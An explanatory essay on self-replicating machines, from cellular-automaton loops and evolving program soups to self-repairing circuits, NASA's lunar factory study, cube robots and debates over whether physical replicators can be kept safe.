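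Early culling helps, sometimes a lot. Erasing 01A meant that 010 and 011 never appeared, so the grid held at most six loops instead of eight. If most partial assignments break a clause early, the population stays small and the limit of 2^(n/2) no longer applies. But culling can't remove assignments that satisfy the formula. Making every variable true easily solves the formula (x1 or x2) and (x3 or x4) and so on, with each variable used once. Each clause excludes only one combination in four, though, so 3^(n/2) assignments survive, and the grid has to hold them all. With 100 variables, that takes at least 6 × 10¹¹ steps.

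Scientific American said in 2001 that SAT had no known efficient solution. In October 2026 OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT (SAT with three variables per clause) takes exponential time. Lance Fortnow reported the result in "The Exponential Time Refutation" on *Computational Complexity* (2026), his blog with Gasarch. P versus NP, the question of whether a truly efficient algorithm exists, is still open.

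### How spontaneous were the loops?

Chou and Reggia's loops appeared without anyone placing them. But the rules already contained everything a loop needs to copy itself, plus a rule that detects the smallest loop and activates it, so four particular parts only had to come together by chance.

A rough calculation shows how little that is. Suppose a quarter of the cells are full and the six possible contents (wire, L, and the arrow in four directions) are equally common. A given cell then has the right content with probability 1/24. The loop can face four ways, so a given two-by-two block is a loop with probability 4/24⁴, or about 1 in 83,000. A 200-by-200 grid whose edges join up has 40,000 overlapping blocks, so it has nearly a 40% chance of containing a loop before the first step, and the stirring provides new chances at every later step.

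The loose parts in Chou and Reggia's grid follow a version of the rules of the Game of Life. *Rethinking Self-Replication* (2025) notes that nobody has shown replicators arising spontaneously in Life. The stirring is much the same in both systems, so the extra rules in Chou and Reggia's grid make loops common there.

Every world has laws, and life on Earth also needed a chemistry that permits replication, but no chemical law detects a particular molecule and activates it. A stronger experiment would use rules whose author did not have the replicator in mind. *Self-Replicating Hierarchical Structures Emerge in a Binary Cellular Automaton* (Yang, 2023) comes closer. It uses a rule under which each cell is either on or off, with no bound bit to set and no special state for a loop. The choice of rule still matters, because most two-state rules are not known to produce self-replicating structures.

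In 1994 John Koza generated 12.5 million small computer programs at random and found a few that copied themselves. He had picked the programs' basic operations by hand, and with those operations he put the odds of a random program copying itself between one in a million and one in a billion. Thomas Ray's Tierra, by contrast, began with an 80-instruction replicator that Ray had written. It evolved parasites, which used other programs' copying code, but it didn't show how a first replicator might arise.

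Agüera y Arcas and colleagues returned to that question in *Computational Life* (2024). They filled a virtual soup with random programs, repeatedly joined two of them end to end, ran the result and split it again. The programs could overwrite themselves and each other. The researchers didn't score programs for copying or include a rule to detect replicators, yet replicators tended to arise, even without random mutation. The word "spontaneous" fits these replicators much better than it fits the loops of 1997.

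The designers' choices still affected the results. The main language in these experiments has instructions that copy a single byte from one place to another, so a replicator only has to combine them into a copying routine. The team also tried a language with only one instruction, which subtracts one number from another and may then jump to a different part of the program. They wrote a replicator in that language by hand, but none arose in their runs.

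## Could such machines be built, and how dangerous would they be?

A physical machine that copies itself has to obtain the space, parts and energy that the grid provides automatically in a simulation. Sipper and Reggia thought cellular automata built directly in electronics would probably be too wasteful for practical use, but they hoped the simulations would inspire other hardware. The magazine printed an example, self-repairing circuits, with their article.

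### A stopwatch with spare cells

George Musser, an editor at Scientific American, described the circuits in a sidebar. Since 1993 Daniel Mange and others at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne had been working on Embryonics, or embryonic electronics. They wanted circuits that tolerate damage as a body does, without a central controller that might fail. One of their early artificial cells was a plastic box about the size of a pack of sticky notes, with a simple processor and four bits of data storage. The cells snap together, and each communicates only with its immediate neighbours, as in a cellular automaton.

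Every cell stores the whole program, which the team called the genome. A cell works out its position from its neighbours and runs only the part of the program for that position. Mange demonstrated this with a stopwatch that shows minutes and seconds, using a row of four cells, one per digit. Two cells count from 0 to 9 and the other two from 0 to 5. An oscillator sends one pulse a second to the rightmost cell, which sends a pulse to the cell on its left each time it returns to zero.

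Each cell also has a button marked KILL. When a visitor presses it, the cell shuts down and its left and right neighbours connect directly. The right-hand neighbour recalculates its position and takes over the dead cell's digit. Its own digit passes to the next cell along, and so on until a spare takes the last digit. The array has 12 cells and the stopwatch uses four, so it can survive at most eight kills.

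Mange's team then applied the idea within cells, building each cell from hundreds of smaller units they called molecules. A molecule has two copies of its logic gate and three of its data bit. If the two gates give different outputs, the molecule shuts down and passes its data and settings to the right. In 2001 the team exhibited a wall-sized clock made of 2,000 such molecules. Musser tried hard to crash it and failed, though the numerals bent over as their pixels shifted. But the cells relied on a central oscillator and sometimes fell out of sync, and the system could not detect damage to a molecule's settings.

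The magazine called this the first application of artificial self-replication, and Musser thought it came very close to a self-replicating machine. That is generous, because people made all 12 of the stopwatch's cells beforehand, and the number of working cells can only fall. In the terms of the simulations, the engineers built the grid and the machine only changes the states of its cells. The stopwatch's ability to repair itself with its eight spare cells is useful, but it cannot make new ones.

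### A factory on the Moon

People built physical systems that copy themselves before Embryonics. In the 1950s Lionel Penrose and his son Roger made plywood units that stayed separate when someone shook them in a box. If the box also held a few units already joined, shaking made the loose ones join into copies of that structure. Sipper's catalogue lists this system and a replicator that Homer Jacobson made from toy trains. In both cases the experimenter supplied the finished parts.

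In 1980 a NASA study team tried to design a self-copying machine that needed no supplied parts. Scientific American names Robert Freitas as the team's leader, but Taylor and Dorin, in their chapter *More Recent Developments*, name Richard Laing and list Freitas as a participant. One of the team's designs starts with a 100-ton "seed" landed on the Moon. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe robots that melt lunar soil into paving slabs for a platform, and others that dig up more soil and bring it in. One part of the factory extracts chemical elements, another makes components and a third assembles them. A roof of solar cells provides the power. Setting up takes a year, after which the factory makes its own weight in machinery every working year. The team stressed that its numbers were crude. *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) gives estimates for the seed's parts that total between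 63 and 146 tons.

In *Feasibility*, the engineering part of the study, the team wrote that output could reach a million tons a year in 10 years and about 4 billion in 18, roughly the industrial output of all humanity. These figures assume that all the factories work together on each new one. With N factories, the next takes only 1/N of a year, so the number of factories grows about 2.7-fold a year. If each factory built only its own copy, the number would double each year, and output after 18 years would be 13 million tons a year, about 1/280 as much. All these figures count working years, and the team's table allows two calendar years for each, so 18 working years would take 36 calendar years.

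A bigger difficulty is what the team called closure. A factory that copies itself without help has to pass three tests:

- **Matter.** Can it handle materials in every way needed to build itself?
- **Energy.** Can it generate enough energy, in the right form?
- **Information.** Can it control the whole process?

Within each of these, the designers also have to check that the factory can make every kind of part, in sufficient numbers and fast enough. Filling a gap means adding a machine, whose own parts may require more machines. If each part requires more than one new part on average, the list never ends. If the average is one half, the list stops at twice its original length, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Von Neumann's double use of the description does not stop this regress in materials.

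The team tried to calculate closure for chemical elements. A factory that uses the 84 elements of American industry would have to process 2,984 kg of lunar soil for every kilogram of factory. A design that needs only 18 elements would require 45 kg. In both cases, the factory could get more than 90% of its material from 2 to 14 kg of soil per kilogram of factory. Because the last few per cent require so much more soil, the team suggested importing them from Earth as "vitamins". Typical candidates were microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light and hard to make.

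The study also proposed a series of demonstrations on Earth. In the first, a robot assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy has to do the same. In the second, the robot also builds other products. In the third, it receives only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and in the fourth, only ores and soil. NASA did not pursue the project, but its stages are still a good way to judge what others have built.

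### Robots made of cubes

*Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005), published in Nature, describes robots made of identical motorised cubes. Its first reference is to Sipper and Reggia. The cubes swivel, so a tower of them can bend over, pick up another cube and set it down. The experimenters put new cubes at "feeding" stations, and the robot stacks them into a second tower, which helps to finish itself. According to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*, a tower of four cubes copied itself in two and a half minutes.

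The cube robots built in Hod Lipson's laboratory at Cornell belong at the first of NASA's stages. They draw power from contacts in the table, as The Engineer reported, and they stop copying when people stop supplying cubes. Each cube is already a small robot with a motor that a tower of cubes could never make, so the tower copies only its arrangement. Lipson answered this kind of objection by treating self-replication as a matter of degree. That seems right, and it also means that the cubes rank low on the scale.

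Other projects work on the parts that the cube robots are given ready-made. RepRap printers, an open-source design from the mid-2000s, print many of their own plastic parts, but people supply the motors and electronics and assemble the printer. Taylor and Dorin judged in 2020 that 3D printing could not yet produce a whole robot, including its electronics, motors and power source, without help. They also describe a proposal by Will Langford and colleagues to build replicators from 13 types of part, and Alex Ellery's work on a replicator made only of lunar materials. Ellery considers printing motors a key hurdle.

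As of late 2026, nobody appears to have shown a machine that makes all its own parts from raw material and assembles them into a working copy. The closest are still robots that assemble supplied modules and printers that make some of their own parts. The NASA team pointed out that one artificial system, the industrial economy as a whole, does achieve closure. That system includes people, and the team did not know how small such a system could be.

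### What the authors say about danger

Sipper and Reggia discuss danger in two sentences near the start of their article and three at the end. At the start, they compare their subject with genetics, nuclear energy and chemistry, and describe a "twofold challenge" of creating replicating machines and "avoiding dystopian predictions of devices running ...". They add that the knowledge gained will help separate good technologies from destructive ones.

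At the end, Sipper and Reggia consider what could happen if physical replicators become practical. They acknowledge "difficult issues", including the scenario of the *Terminator* films, in which artificial creatures outcompete natural ones. They prefer the "more optimistic, and more probable" scenario, in which people harness replicators to benefit humanity. They write that the key will be to follow William of Ockham's advice not to multiply entities beyond necessity.

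They give no reason for "more probable" beyond citing *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, an essay by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky that the magazine had published in 1994. Minsky's answer to the title question is "Yes, but they will be our children." He expected people to replace their bodies and brains with better ones and to build minds that think a million times faster. This is a forecast of machines succeeding us, so it hardly supports the claim that we will keep them harnessed.

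The quotation from Ockham is wrong too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William of Ockham*, he did not use the wording about entities. He preferred "It is useless to do with more what can be done with less", and he was arguing against unnecessary hypotheses, not unnecessary things. Sipper and Reggia presumably wanted the pun on "multiplied". As advice, the maxim means that people should make no more replicators than they need, which is sensible but leaves open who decides and what stops a machine that can copy itself.

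The Foresight Institute, a think tank concerned with nanotechnology, had already drawn up more specific guidelines for molecular machines in 1999 and 2000, which Freitas and Merkle reproduce in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. The guidelines rule out machines that can replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. They suggest making a replicator depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not occur in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside, and programming a termination date into it. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines were perhaps "a bit too cautious".

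### Is exact copying safe?

Sipper came closer to an argument in *Book Review* (2005), his review of Freitas and Merkle's book. He wrote that replication, his word for exact copying, "has the advantage of being safer due to the lack of evolution".

Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* reports that Ellery has proposed a cap on replication cycles. If each line of machines may go through ten cycles and every machine makes one copy per cycle, a single machine can lead to at most 1,024. Exact copying keeps the cap in place, but if the cap can mutate, a machine that loses it will outbreed all the others, and natural selection will favour the fault that the designers feared most.

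Machines that copy themselves exactly, without any mutation, can still do harm through their numbers alone. If the population doubles every day, one machine becomes about 1.1 trillion in 40 days. The NASA team estimated that about 3 billion lunar seeds would cover the whole surface of the Moon, and a population that starts with one seed would pass that number at its thirty-second doubling.

In November 1988 Robert Morris's worm, a program that copied itself but did not evolve, spread across the internet and caused widespread damage. A worm doesn't face the problem of closure, because every computer it reaches already has the memory, processor and power it needs.

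A designer also cannot guarantee exact copies just by leaving mutation out. Sayama's evoloops have no mutation rule, yet they vary when they collide. Langton's loops usually die when they are crowded, so the outcome depends largely on how a damaged machine fails. The Foresight guidelines recommend encrypting a replicator's self-description, so that any copying error scrambles the whole description and the offspring cannot work.

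Useful machines may be especially hard to restrict to exact copying. The NASA team thought that any machine able to reproduce in a largely unstructured environment would probably need some ability to reprogram itself. A lunar factory has to cope with ground nobody has surveyed in detail and breakdowns nobody predicted. The more freedom it has to adapt, the less its designers can rely on Sipper's distinction.

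Freitas and Merkle call a replicator "inherently safe" only if it cannot survive mutation or evolve and also does not compete with living things for resources. Sipper's remark covers only the first condition. A machine that copied itself perfectly and used plants as raw material would meet that condition but still be a catastrophe.

### What limits runaway growth?

The strongest argument against runaway doubling is that closure is hard to achieve. If 5% of a 100-ton factory has to come from Earth, each copy needs a five-ton delivery. A stock of 500 tons allows 100 copies, and then growth stops, however much soil and sunlight remain. The cube robots are an extreme case, because experimenters can stop them from multiplying by withholding the cubes.

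Cost also limits the danger, at least on the Moon. The last few per cent of closure are so expensive that a factory is cheaper if it depends on its owners for some parts. Space is another limit. Two participants in the NASA study argued that factories packed together on a surface soon enclose one another, so their growth becomes quadratic instead of exponential, much like that of the loops that solve logic problems. The team answered that factories could leave channels open for materials, so lack of space is a weaker limit than the need for vitamins.

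Machines with incomplete closure still depend on supplied parts, but engineers are trying to remove that dependence. Complete closure was the final stage of NASA's programme and is the purpose of Ellery's lunar design. Dependence on supplied parts will protect people in future only if designers deliberately keep it after learning to do without it. Ellery seems well aware of this. In *To evolve or not to evolve*, Ellery and Eiben propose several layers of protection, the first of which is to deny machines self-replication and use centralised mass manufacturing.

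### Knowledge as a safeguard or a hazard

Sixteen months before Sipper and Reggia's article, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published a much darker one, *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He thought self-replication made these technologies more dangerous than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He also expected that individuals and small groups could misuse them with knowledge alone, without large facilities or rare materials.

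Sipper and Reggia disagreed directly with Joy on this point, though they did not mention him. They expected knowledge to help people tell good technologies from destructive ones. Joy thought the knowledge itself was the hazard and wanted researchers to give up some lines of work. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these developments were inevitable, and he called for ethical guidelines and oversight instead.

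Research on replicators has produced the kind of knowledge Sipper and Reggia hoped for. Closure analysis shows which machines could replicate out of control, and the colliding loops show how exact copying can break down. But recognising a destructive design does not stop anyone from building it. Joy's claim about knowledge fits engineered microbes better than a 100-ton factory on the Moon, which needs much more than knowledge. Microbes are living cells, which already achieve closure and can often find what they need in the environment.

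Freitas and Merkle draw the opposite lesson from biology. People have always lived with replicators and depend on crops, farm animals, yeast and the bacteria that make insulin, and Freitas and Merkle see "every reason to expect this success to continue". This history shows that replicators can be enormously useful, but it also includes epidemics, and people did not design most of the organisms they learned to manage. Freitas and Merkle still want national and international law to prohibit any artificial physical replicator that is not inherently safe, and they expect defences modelled on those against disease to deal with people who break the law. Sipper recommended the book "wholeheartedly" but did not say whether he supported the ban.

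A ban also has to specify what it covers. In *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, Taylor and Dorin (2020) distinguish standard-replicators, which only copy themselves, from evo-replicators, which can evolve, and maker-replicators, which also manufacture other goods. Von Neumann's design is both an evo-replicator and a maker-replicator. Sipper's comparison between replication and reproduction covers evolution but not manufacture. The lunar factory is a maker-replicator, and its owners could use it to produce weapons as easily as solar cells, without any copying error or loss of control.

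A general-purpose factory might also be able to copy itself after a single change of program, even if nobody has ever used it that way. Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* makes the related argument that self-replication is a poor criterion for judging whether a machine might get out of control or be misused. A regulator would learn more by asking what the machine can make, where it gets its parts and who can change its instructions.
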